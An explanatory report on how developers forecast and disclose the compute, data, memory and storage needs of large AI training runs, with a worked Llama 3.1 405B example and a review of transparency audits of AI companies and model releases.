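# Disclosure of compute, data and storage requirements of large AI training programmes

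## What does a large training run need, and what counts as disclosing it in advance?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. This uses a great deal of expensive equipment for weeks or months, so the developer has to estimate beforehand how much computing power, data, memory and storage it will take. Disclosure means telling someone outside the company what those requirements are, whether before, during or after training. The information may go to the public or only to a single government office.

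The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for policymakers by over 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model then learns general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, usually on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding good answers. People generally use *final training run* to mean pre-training. The run is final in relation to the smaller experiments that lead up to it, but post-training still follows.

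### Inside the run

*K2-Horizon* (2026) is the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It describes the training of the largest, which has about 375 billion parameters, in enough detail to follow. The developers trained this model on batches of about 34 million tokens, which are the units of text a model reads, each around three quarters of an English word. In each training step, the model processed one batch, predicting each token from the ones before it. The training software then compared the predictions with the real text and adjusted the parameters slightly according to how they had contributed to the errors. The team ran 450,000 steps, which comes to 15.1 trillion tokens.

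**Compute** is the arithmetic that training requires, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single basic calculation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations over the whole training process, and they warn against confusing it with a chip's speed, which is given in FLOP per second. Their example is an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest runs probably passed that level in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the same safety report.

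In practice it would take even longer, because chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Developers therefore often count in GPU-hours instead. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, however much computation it does in that time.

**Data** can be measured in tokens or in bytes (a byte holds about one letter of English). Training on more tokens takes more computation, while the number of bytes determines how much storage the data needs. All the training data that the K2 team released for its six models takes up 21.6 terabytes, or trillion bytes, which would fit on a few large hard disks. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training material were synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them, and generating them also took computing power.

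**Memory** is the fast, temporary space on or beside the chips that holds the model during training. The finished K2 model occupies 758 gigabytes (billion bytes), and each chip the team used has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the finished parameters alone would take six chips. Training needs much more, because the software also stores pending corrections and a running record of earlier ones. The team gave each chip a small slice of all this data and had it fetch the rest of a layer from its neighbours when needed, which causes constant traffic between chips. A memory requirement therefore sets a minimum number of chips and helps determine how fast the links between them must be.

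**Storage** is long-term disk space for training data, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Checkpoints take up a lot of space. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean infrastructure company Lablup, reports measurements from 55 days of training a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 chips. For most of that period, the system saved a checkpoint of about 1.3 terabytes about every 2.2 hours. Storage use on the cluster rose from about 450 to 963 terabytes, mostly because of checkpoints. That increase is more than twenty times the size of the whole K2 data release.

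Developers save checkpoints so often because machines fail. The chips in the Lablup cluster had 192 gigabytes of memory each, nearly 97 terabytes in total, and a crash erases whatever they hold. Across 23 abnormal stops, the run lost an average of about an hour of progress each time, and reloading took another half an hour. The K2 team saved every 250 steps and deleted most of the old copies to save space. It still had to rewind the big run past its latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps, nearly 1 per cent of the run. The official count of 15.1 trillion tokens excludes those abandoned stretches, so the chips did more arithmetic than it implies.

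Storage speed matters as well as size. When the operators of the Lablup cluster first scaled up to 60 machines, loading took more than 8 hours instead of minutes. A fix brought the time below 8 minutes. Tests on two to four machines had not revealed the problem. Forecasts based on small trials can miss delays like this.

### The run, the programme and the company

A single run is one part of a *training programme*, which is everything that leads to a model or a series of models, including data preparation, experiments, the final training run and the training after it. The final run's share depends on what it is compared with. The K2 team reports that pre-training took most of the compute used to make its models, but final runs are a minority of a whole company's research and development spending on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and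 Wu, 2026) estimates their share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI, and at 12.3 and 22.6 per cent for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models.

These estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent without its family of video models, whose cost Denain and Wu had to guess. They also measured spending, and research tends to use chips less efficiently than a big run does, so the final run's share of computation is probably higher. But they counted post-training as part of the final run, which raises its share. None of this looks large enough to bring the final run's share above half, at least for these three companies.

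Readers of a disclosed number therefore need to know what it covers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has an unusually careful table of GPU-hours, totalling about 53,000. The developers state that they left out tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes) and experimental branches. The figure covers only the runs that led directly to the released model. The whole programme used more, but outsiders cannot work out how much more.

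Legal compute limits raise the same problem of scope. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training towards a limit because, they argued, fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model, usually added around 1 per cent. Under Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data also count. The 1 per cent estimate dates from 2024. Models now train on trillions of synthetic tokens, so the European approach may make a bigger difference than it did then.

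A third quantity, and the one most often in the news, is a company's *capacity*, the computing power it owns or rents. Companies usually give it in gigawatts of electrical power. The research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI*, puts the largest AI data centres at close to a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. The largest it knows of, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips.

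A figure like that does not measure the size of a training run, because capacity also serves paying users and experiments, and its owner may rent some of it out. Epoch AI notes, for example, that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Capacity and run size can even move in different directions. When explaining why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI observed that the growth of training runs had slowed while data centre construction continued.

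### When, to whom and how precisely

Three questions are enough to describe any disclosure: when the company makes it, who receives it, and how exact it is.

Advance disclosure here means telling anyone outside the company, before a training run is finished, what the run will need. A figure given halfway through a three-month run therefore counts, though people who hoped to prepare get only half the notice they would have had if the company had disclosed it at the start.

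The audience for a disclosure may be the public, a government, a supplier or investors. Suppliers learn a lot in the ordinary course of business. MiniMax, for example, rents all its research computing from cloud companies, which must know roughly how much it uses. Epoch AI explains that the OpenAI spending totals behind the 9.6 per cent came from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The totals were partly a forecast, because they included projections for the final quarter of that year. They covered the whole company's spending, with no figure for any one run.

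Developers can disclose a requirement as an exact figure, a range, or a yes or no against a threshold. A yes is imprecise because "above 10²⁵ FLOP" is equally true of a run that just crosses the threshold and of one ten times larger. Exact figures are also hard to interpret when their scope is unclear. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the published documentation of 41 model releases against fixed criteria. Disclosure of training data size met the standard in 37 cases, but disclosure of the final run's compute did so in only two. Some of the developers that did not meet the standard for compute had published GPU-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail on the method or on the stage of training the number covered.

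Three familiar kinds of disclosure show how far apart the answers can be.

| Disclosure | When | To whom | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models | After the run | Everyone | Exact for parameters and tokens |
| A notice to the European Commission | Before the run, if the developer already expects to cross the threshold | A regulator | At its simplest, a yes against 10²⁵ FLOP |
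| OpenAI's figure for the power of its data centres | At a time of the company's choosing | Everyone | A total for the company, nothing for a single run |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a typical post-release technical report, though a detailed one. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The report includes the batch sizes and learning rates used in pre-training, but not the total compute in GPU-hours or FLOP. Outsiders can estimate the compute from the other details, but only once the model exists.

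Unlike DeepSeek's publication, a notice to a regulator can come before the training run starts, because a developer can estimate the compute in advance. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission of a model above the compute threshold. The notice is a confidential report to a government, so the public need not learn the number.

Unlike the other figures, the gigawatt figure describes OpenAI's total data-centre power. Epoch AI found its disclosure helpful because it allows an estimate of the company's share of the world's AI computing. However early it is published, it does not count as advance disclosure of a training run under the definition above, because the next run could use a tenth of the capacity or most of it. Much public discussion treats the two kinds of disclosure as the same.

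### Who would use a forecast

The most obvious users of advance disclosure are the people who test models for dangerous abilities. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that government safety institutes could keep staff free for testing if they knew when a run would end. A government could also use expected compute to see whether a run is about to cross a legal threshold. He adds that forecasts of compute, duration, dataset size and ability should be consistent with each other, so officials would have reason to ask questions if they were not. Figures disclosed after a run go out of date quickly for this purpose, because the training compute of leading language models is growing about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's count.

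Electricity planners would probably find a capacity figure more useful than a forecast for a single training run. They need a site, a date and a number of megawatts, and they need them early because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

Disclosure would give researchers a figure they now have to guess. To work out the cost of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, and estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. These ranges imply between about 86 million and nearly 400 million GPU-hours.

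Belfield accepts that disclosing expected dates and compute could give rivals an idea of a company's release plans, costs and likely performance, and that a rival might then change its own schedule to release first.

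## How do developers forecast what a run will need?

Developers can often fix their compute budget before they design the model, because they know how many chips they will have and for how long (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*). The budget generally allows only one training run at the largest size, so developers experiment on much smaller models and use the results to choose the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The memory and storage requirements follow largely from those two numbers.

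### Dividing the compute budget

With a fixed amount of compute, developers can train a large model on a modest amount of text or a smaller model on more. Researchers compare these options by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They predict the loss of larger runs with a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to the losses of many small runs.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the best-known early scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens. When there was plenty of text, each doubling of the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent, and this held over a very wide range of sizes. They concluded that extra compute should go mostly into model size, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it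 on only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the large models of the next two years followed this pattern, with 175 billion to 530 billion parameters and, in nearly all cases, about 300 billion tokens of training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer after training more than 400 models. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, giving the smaller models more text so that every run in a group used the same compute. In each group, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models could not learn much from all their text and larger ones had read too little. The team fitted a line through the nine best results and extended it to larger budgets. They concluded that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, so a run with ten times the compute should use roughly three times as much of each.

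They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It used the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it on a wide range of tests. The team traced part of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. Kaplan's group planned every run for the same number of tokens and used the losses partway through to estimate how shorter runs would do. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule set for their length, which the team says contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of training text.

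The choice of rule greatly affects a data forecast. A developer with Gopher's budget who followed the earlier practice would have prepared less than a quarter of the text that Chinchilla used. The best ratio is also not always 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work which found that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text. Developers therefore tend to repeat the experiments on their own data.

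Meta did so for Llama 3, a family of models whose technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes the planning unusually fully. The team trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP. It then extended the fitted curve to its real budget, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was nearly 4,000 times larger than the largest experiment. The curve pointed to a model of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. The valley becomes flatter as budgets grow, so a small mistake in the split costs little. (Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation exactly. The two constants that Meta printed give about 10.5 trillion tokens.)

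Meta used the same small runs, together with its older Llama 2 models, to predict the new model's scores on standard tests. It reports that the prediction was only slightly too low, giving one test of science questions as an example. If that is typical, a developer may have a fair idea of a model's scores on some tests before the final training run starts.

The scaling laws above give the ratio of tokens to parameters that minimises the cost of training. Developers sometimes depart from it deliberately because they also pay each time someone uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta therefore trained its smaller Llama 3 models on far more text than was optimal under its scaling law. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists other cases, including Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on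 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter.

### Counting the arithmetic

Once a developer has chosen the size and the amount of text, it can estimate the training compute with a short formula:

**C = 6 × P × D**

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Text that the model reads twice counts twice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same formula and accept errors of up to 30 per cent. In one of their examples, a model read 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

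Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 in the formula comes from. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The formula leaves out the smaller amount of arithmetic needed to compare each token with the earlier ones in the same passage. This amount grows with the length of the passage and is no longer small when a model trains on very long documents.

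This formula gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla. *UberWeb* puts Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10²⁴, almost three times as much for a model with about a ninth of the parameters. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to what a run needs.

For *mixture-of-experts* models, P should include only the parameters that are active for each token. Most of the parameters in such a model belong to separate groups called experts, and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them, so the other experts do no arithmetic for that token. If a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training compute is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is twenty times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold of 10²⁵.

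The other standard method starts from the chips:

**C = N × L × H × U**

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out two methods that outsiders use to estimate a run's compute after a release. One estimates it from the model's parameters and training tokens, and the other calculates it as N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. A developer can combine the methods before a run by estimating the compute from the parameters and tokens, then dividing it by N × H × U to get the training time.

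H is in the chip's specifications, but it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so using the wrong figure doubles or halves the answer. U is harder to know, but Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical range for large runs.

Developers can narrow that range with a short trial on the real machines. NVIDIA's instructions for testing a Llama model include a trial of 50 steps. Each step took about 12.8 seconds and processed 252 passages of 8,192 tokens, or about 161,000 tokens a second. At that speed, a trillion tokens would take 72 days. This estimate assumes that the cluster will perform as well over the whole run as it did in the trial, which lasted only a few minutes.

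### Memory and storage

Memory depends mainly on how many numbers the training software has to hold for each parameter. With 32-bit numbers, which take up 4 bytes each, the usual count is:

- 4 bytes for the parameter itself, also called a weight.
- 4 bytes for its gradient, the correction that the latest batch suggests.
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The optimiser, the part of the software that updates the parameters, uses them to decide how far to move each one.

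That makes 16 bytes per parameter. Many developers do the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keep an extra 2-byte copy of the weights for it, which brings the total to 18. A finished model, such as the K2 model described earlier, often needs only 2 bytes per parameter. Training therefore needs about eight times as much memory as storing the result, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation. The memory for those depends on the batch size and the length of the passages, so it is harder to predict. Software can discard some of them and recompute them later, which saves memory but takes more time.

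Memory limits can change a training plan. Kaplan and colleagues had to use a different optimiser for their models with more than a billion parameters because the usual one needed too much memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips must hold every expert, including the idle ones, so the full parameter count affects memory needs but not compute.

A storage forecast mainly covers the raw data, the filtered data, and the size of one checkpoint times the number the developer keeps. English text takes up about 4 bytes per token. Kaplan and colleagues turned 96 gigabytes of web pages into 22.9 billion tokens. The raw data can be much larger than the filtered data, but outsiders rarely learn by how much. Meta removed duplicate pages, documents and lines, then pages with too much repetition or unsuitable words, and finally pages that its quality classifiers scored poorly. It did not publish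 how much data it started with.

A checkpoint has to include the weights and the two running averages, about 12 bytes per parameter, so that training can resume where it stopped. It can leave out the gradients because the next batch will replace them. Lablup measured 1.3-terabyte checkpoints for its 102-billion-parameter model, or nearly 13 bytes per parameter, which suggests the rule is roughly right. Developers choose how many checkpoints to keep, and that number can easily affect storage needs more than the size of the data does.

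### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is still a useful example because Meta published the inputs to these calculations, though newer models are larger and better. It is a dense model, meaning every parameter is active for every token. Meta chose this design partly because it expected training to be more stable.

| What to forecast | Calculation | Result |
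|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip time | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (989 trillion FLOP per second × 41 per cent) | 26 million GPU-hours |
| Memory | 405 billion parameters × 16 bytes | 6.5 terabytes |
| Training text | 15.6 trillion tokens × 4 bytes | 62 terabytes |
| One checkpoint | 405 billion parameters × 12 bytes | 4.9 terabytes |

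**Compute.** The formula's result matches the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta reports, but this is weak confirmation, since Meta may well have used the same formula. NVIDIA's more independent count for this model is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a passage of 8,192 tokens, about 9 per cent more than the formula gives. The computation needed to compare tokens with each other, which the formula ignores, accounts for about half of the difference.

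Meta's model card, the summary sheet it published with the models, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips for the 405B model, 19 per cent more than the 26 million in the table. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so they achieved roughly 35 per cent of their peak over the whole run. Meta measured 38 to 43 per cent while the chips were working.

Two things that Meta reports could explain most of the gap. After the main stage, Meta trained the model to handle long documents on about 800 billion further tokens, which are not part of the 15.6 trillion, in passages that grew to 128,000 tokens. By the simple formula, this would add about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The real figure is probably higher, because the computation that the formula ignores is much larger for long passages. Meta also says that the cluster spent more than 90 per cent of the elapsed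 time on useful training. At exactly 90 per cent, the total would be about 30.4 million GPU-hours, very close to the published figure. However, Meta does not break the hours down, so some may have gone to post-training.

The published hours come to 78 days when spread over the 16,384 chips that Meta used at its largest scale. The estimate of 26 million hours would have come to 66 days.

**Memory.** The 6.5 terabytes would fill 81 chips with 80 gigabytes each, the type Meta used. In practice, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, the recipe for its performance test, requires at least 576 such chips. The extra memory has to hold intermediate results and buffers for communication between chips, and to allow for some waste because the model does not divide into perfectly equal pieces.

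Meta had 28 times NVIDIA's minimum of 576 chips, so memory was not the main reason for the size of its cluster. The same number of GPU-hours would have taken about six years on 576 chips. Memory still affected how Meta divided the model among the chips. To compare arrangements, its engineers built one tool to estimate how much memory each would use and another to predict its speed.

Llama 3's training text needs little storage by the standards of a data centre. It would take up about 62 terabytes as plain text, at 4 bytes per token. A list of token numbers would take up about the same, because software would normally use 4 bytes for each number. (Llama 3 has 128,000 possible tokens, too many to number with 2 bytes.) The storage system that Meta describes holds 240 petabytes (240,000 terabytes) across 7,500 servers, so the text would fill about 1/3,900 of it. A thousand full checkpoints would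 fill about 2 per cent.

Meta does not say what filled the rest. Some of the space probably held raw web pages, images and video for related models, and data for other projects, and some may have been empty. The system also had to be fast, because thousands of chips save their shares of a checkpoint at the same moment and may have to pause until the data is written. At the system's sustained speed of 2 terabytes per second, one checkpoint would take about two and a half seconds. Figures for a company's storage system, like those for its power capacity, are therefore a poor guide to what one run needs.

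### Why forecasts miss

**Hardware failures** are frequent, but developers can allow for them. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. It attributed 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, mostly in the chips. One failed chip can force the whole job to restart because all the chips work on the same step together. The Lablup cluster, with 504 chips, had 23 abnormal stops in a similar period. Meta had about 32 times as many chips and 18 times as many interruptions. The two companies may not have counted in the same way, but the comparison suggests that failures increase with cluster size and that developers can use past experience to plan for them. Automatic recovery limits the disruption, and engineers had to step in substantially only three times during Meta's 54 days.

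Chips also slow down without failing, and a single slow chip can hold up thousands of others. The speed of Meta's cluster varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, because the chips throttled in the midday heat. Larger clusters also lose more time to communication. When Meta doubled the number of chips, the share of peak speed it achieved fell from 43 to 41 per cent. Effects like these are each small, and together they usually change the chip time by some tens of per cent at most.

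Changes of plan can matter more. During the run, Meta added more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and cut back on text it found to be of poor quality. That changed the data requirement but not the compute. Developers can also stop a run early or extend it. Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a loss curve roughly predicts the loss after much longer training, so a team can decide partway through whether more training is worth the cost. If a run goes wrong, the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint, as the K2 team did, or abandon the run altogether.

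The formula for the final training run leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the generating model is the same size as the model being trained, generation adds about a third to the compute needed to train on that text. But developers usually discard some of what they generate. If they keep one sample in ten, generating the text takes more than three times as much compute as training on it.

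In post-training, Meta similarly generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and a separate model picked the best one for the next round of training. Generating 20 answers would take nearly seven times as much arithmetic as training on the chosen one. The total was probably still small compared with pre-training, because the amount of post-training text was modest. The K2 team, by contrast, produced trillions of synthetic tokens, and a forecast for a project like that needs a separate line for generation.

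**Reinforcement learning** is probably the largest source of forecasting error for new models, because scaling laws from pre-training do not predict how much compute it will need. In this stage of post-training, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software reinforces whatever worked. The compute depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the length of the attempts. The length can change as the model learns, and the developer may continue training for as long as the results improve.

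In 2024 it was reasonable for forecasts to leave out compute used after pre-training. Apart from a small robotics model, the highest figure Heim and Koessler knew of for fine-tuning was about 14 per cent of pre-training compute. Meta used relatively simple post-training methods for Llama 3 and avoided more complex forms of reinforcement learning, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. Later models have relied much more on reinforcement learning, but developers seldom publish a separate figure for its compute, so it is hard to say how much it now uses.

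Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training, because most of the work is generating text, which leaves more of a chip's peak speed unused. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed that chips reached 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. If chips reached 25 per cent in pre-training and 5 per cent in reinforcement learning, a developer whose reinforcement learning needed a tenth as much arithmetic as its pre-training would need 50 per cent more GPU-hours than for pre-training alone.

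## What is published once a run is over?

Once a training run ends, its developer knows how many chips ran, for how long and on how much text. Two recent audits, one of companies and one of individual releases, measured how much of this information developers publish. In both, developers were more open about the size of their training data than about their compute.

### Scoring the companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they have disclosed about their main foundation model, from the data that went into it to the people who use it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on. The index has appeared three times since 2023.

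Seven of the companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote reports that answered the 100 questions. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers compiled answers from public documents with the help of an AI agent that searched for them. Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by nearly 10 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into taking part.

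The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. That fall probably overstates how much the companies changed. The researchers kept only nine of the old indicators as they were, wrote 55 new ones and made some of the rest stricter. They also added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. In 2024, all 14 companies in the index submitted their own reports. Mistral lost 37 points after it stopped submitting one, but Meta lost 29 even though it submitted one.

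AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, is a clearer example of declining disclosure. In 2024 it disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure for its new model, although the company still had the third-highest score in the index.

Nine of the indicators concern compute. They cover the compute used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the length of the run, the type and number of chips, the provider of the computers, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides its compute among its teams.

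| Compute indicators met, out of 9 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | IBM, Writer |
| 4 | DeepSeek |
| 2 | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 1 | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

Only nine companies scored any points, and all nine named their compute provider. The four companies with a single point must therefore have earned it for naming their provider. Google trains on its own computers, so this disclosure reveals very little in its case.

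Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. They were also the only ones to disclose the total compute including experiments, or the energy and water that the run used. DeepSeek met 44 per cent of the compute indicators by disclosing the length of the run, the chips, the provider and how compute was divided among teams. It did not get the point for the amount of compute, though outsiders can work out a figure from its reports.

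The two companies with full marks train fairly cheap models. IBM put the total cost of a Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. Wan and colleagues point out that the models that probably used the most compute come from the companies that disclose the least about it. The index therefore has its best compute figures for models far too small to cross the legal thresholds.

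None of the 100 indicators covers memory or storage. IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources behind a model, and it could have done so without publishing a figure for either. The indicator on chips comes closest, because anyone who knows the type and number of chips can work out their total memory. Storage can't be worked out in a similar way. The indicator on data size covers only the data that the developer trained on, and the scoring guidance explicitly excludes data that it collected but did not use. A developer can therefore meet this indicator and still leave out most of what its storage system had to hold.

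### Scoring the releases

Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the index's indicators, all relevant to pre-training, to 41 downloadable model releases from 17 families. For 27 of them, the developer released the parameters but little else, which makes them *open-weight* models. For the other 14, the developer also released training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it.

The 14 more open releases met 16 of the 24 indicators on average, against about 5 for the 27 open-weight releases. This gap is partly circular, because releasing code and data put a model in the more open group and also earned it points. All 14 came with training code, but only OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Cerebras-GPT, from a chip company, met the indicator for the compute of the final run. None of the open-weight releases met it.

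| Indicator | Releases that met it, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 37 |
| Type and number of chips | 19 |
| Provider of the computers | 17 |
| Length of the run | 2 |
| Compute of the final training run | 2 |

The low compute score depends on a strict rule that gives each indicator one point or none, with no credit for a partial answer. To earn the compute point, a developer must report the amount of compute and explain how it measured or estimated it. Meta published a compute budget and GPU-hours for Llama 3.1, which the previous section's worked example uses, but it scored zero because it did not explain its method.

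The result of two in 41 therefore means that developers almost never document their compute fully, though the other 39 releases may still give outsiders some useful information. The length of the run has a similar problem, because a developer gets the point only by giving both the elapsed time and the number of chip-hours. The audit's yes-or-no scores cannot show how many releases give any usable compute figure.

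Other choices push the scores up. The audit generally required a technical report, which favours well-documented models, and when one report covered several versions of a model, disclosure for a single version could earn the point for all of them. The audit also left out models that people cannot download. That exclusion probably explains most of the difference on data size, which was disclosed for 37 of 41 releases in the audit but by only five of 13 companies in the index.

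Islam and Zaman also made 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family. The newer release scored lower in 11, higher in six and the same in seven. On the compute indicators alone, newer releases lost ten points and gained six. OLMo 3 has the same total score as OLMo 2, even though the information disclosed changed. Its developers added the type and number of chips, but no longer named the provider or met the standard for compute.

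A lost point does not show that a developer withdrew anything, because the audit credited older documents only if the newer release said that they still applied. Supporting material has also had longer to accumulate for older releases. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring. Both researchers then checked every decision, but the second worked from the first's records, so the audit has no independent estimate of its error rate.

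DeepSeek's scores are nevertheless consistent with a real decline. Its six releases scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The report on its V3 model gave the type and number of chips, and the company's later releases did not meet that standard.

### Three recent releases compared

The table below compares models from an open project, an open-weight company and a closed company (one that lets people use its model but not download it). The first two columns are based on the K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 reports described earlier. The third is based on the index's scores for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

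| | K2-Horizon, largest model (2026) | DeepSeek-V4, larger model (2026) | OpenAI o3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | 450,000 steps of about 34 million tokens each; pre-training took most of the compute | No total, but enough detail for an estimate | Nothing, not even the provider |
| **Data** | 15.1 trillion tokens, with 21.6 terabytes of training data released for the whole family | 33 trillion tokens | No size |
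| **Memory** | 141 gigabytes per chip; 758 gigabytes for the finished model | 1.6 trillion parameters, which implies about 26 terabytes during training | No parameter count, so no basis for an estimate |
| **Storage** | A checkpoint every 250 steps, with most old copies deleted | The token count implies about 130 terabytes of text | No basis for an estimate |

The figures for DeepSeek's memory and storage are rough estimates made for this report, using the previous section's rules of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter and 4 bytes per token. DeepSeek may well have used less memory by storing some numbers less precisely. Still, an outsider can get within a small multiple of the true figures from only two published numbers, the parameter and token counts. The K2 team published much more, including how often its run failed, which can't be worked out from the model's size.

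Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a closed company, and its Claude 4 also scored zero on all nine of the index's compute indicators and on all five that describe the training data. Both companies disclose more about risk. Each met 60 per cent of the indicators on risks and 80 per cent of those on the measures it takes to reduce them.

### How outsiders estimate the rest

Researchers try to fill these gaps with estimates. Epoch AI keeps a database of 3,731 AI models and has a training compute figure, sometimes its own estimate, for 38 per cent of them. It has the number of chips for 23 per cent, the training time for 15 per cent and, for 2 per cent, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. The database includes many older models, so these percentages do not describe today's leading companies. Like the two audits, it has no category for memory or storage.

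To estimate compute, Epoch AI generally uses the best method that the public information allows:

1. If the developer has published a compute figure, Epoch AI records it.
2. If the developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, Epoch AI counts the arithmetic from those. It prefers this to the next method, which usually involves a guess about how busy the chips were.
3. If only the hardware is known, it uses the chip-based formula from the previous section and usually assumes that the chips reached 30 to 50 per cent of their peak speed.
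4. If there is too little information for any of these, it looks at test scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute for each of many tests, and reads off how much compute would normally go with the new model's scores.

ImageGPT, an image model OpenAI described in 2020, shows how the third method works. OpenAI said that training it took roughly 2,500 days of work by V100 chips. It did not say how precisely the chips stored each number, so Epoch AI guessed 16 bits, which was common at large companies by then. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second at that precision. If the chips achieved 30 per cent of this, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50 per cent, it would be 1.35 × 10²², or two-thirds more.

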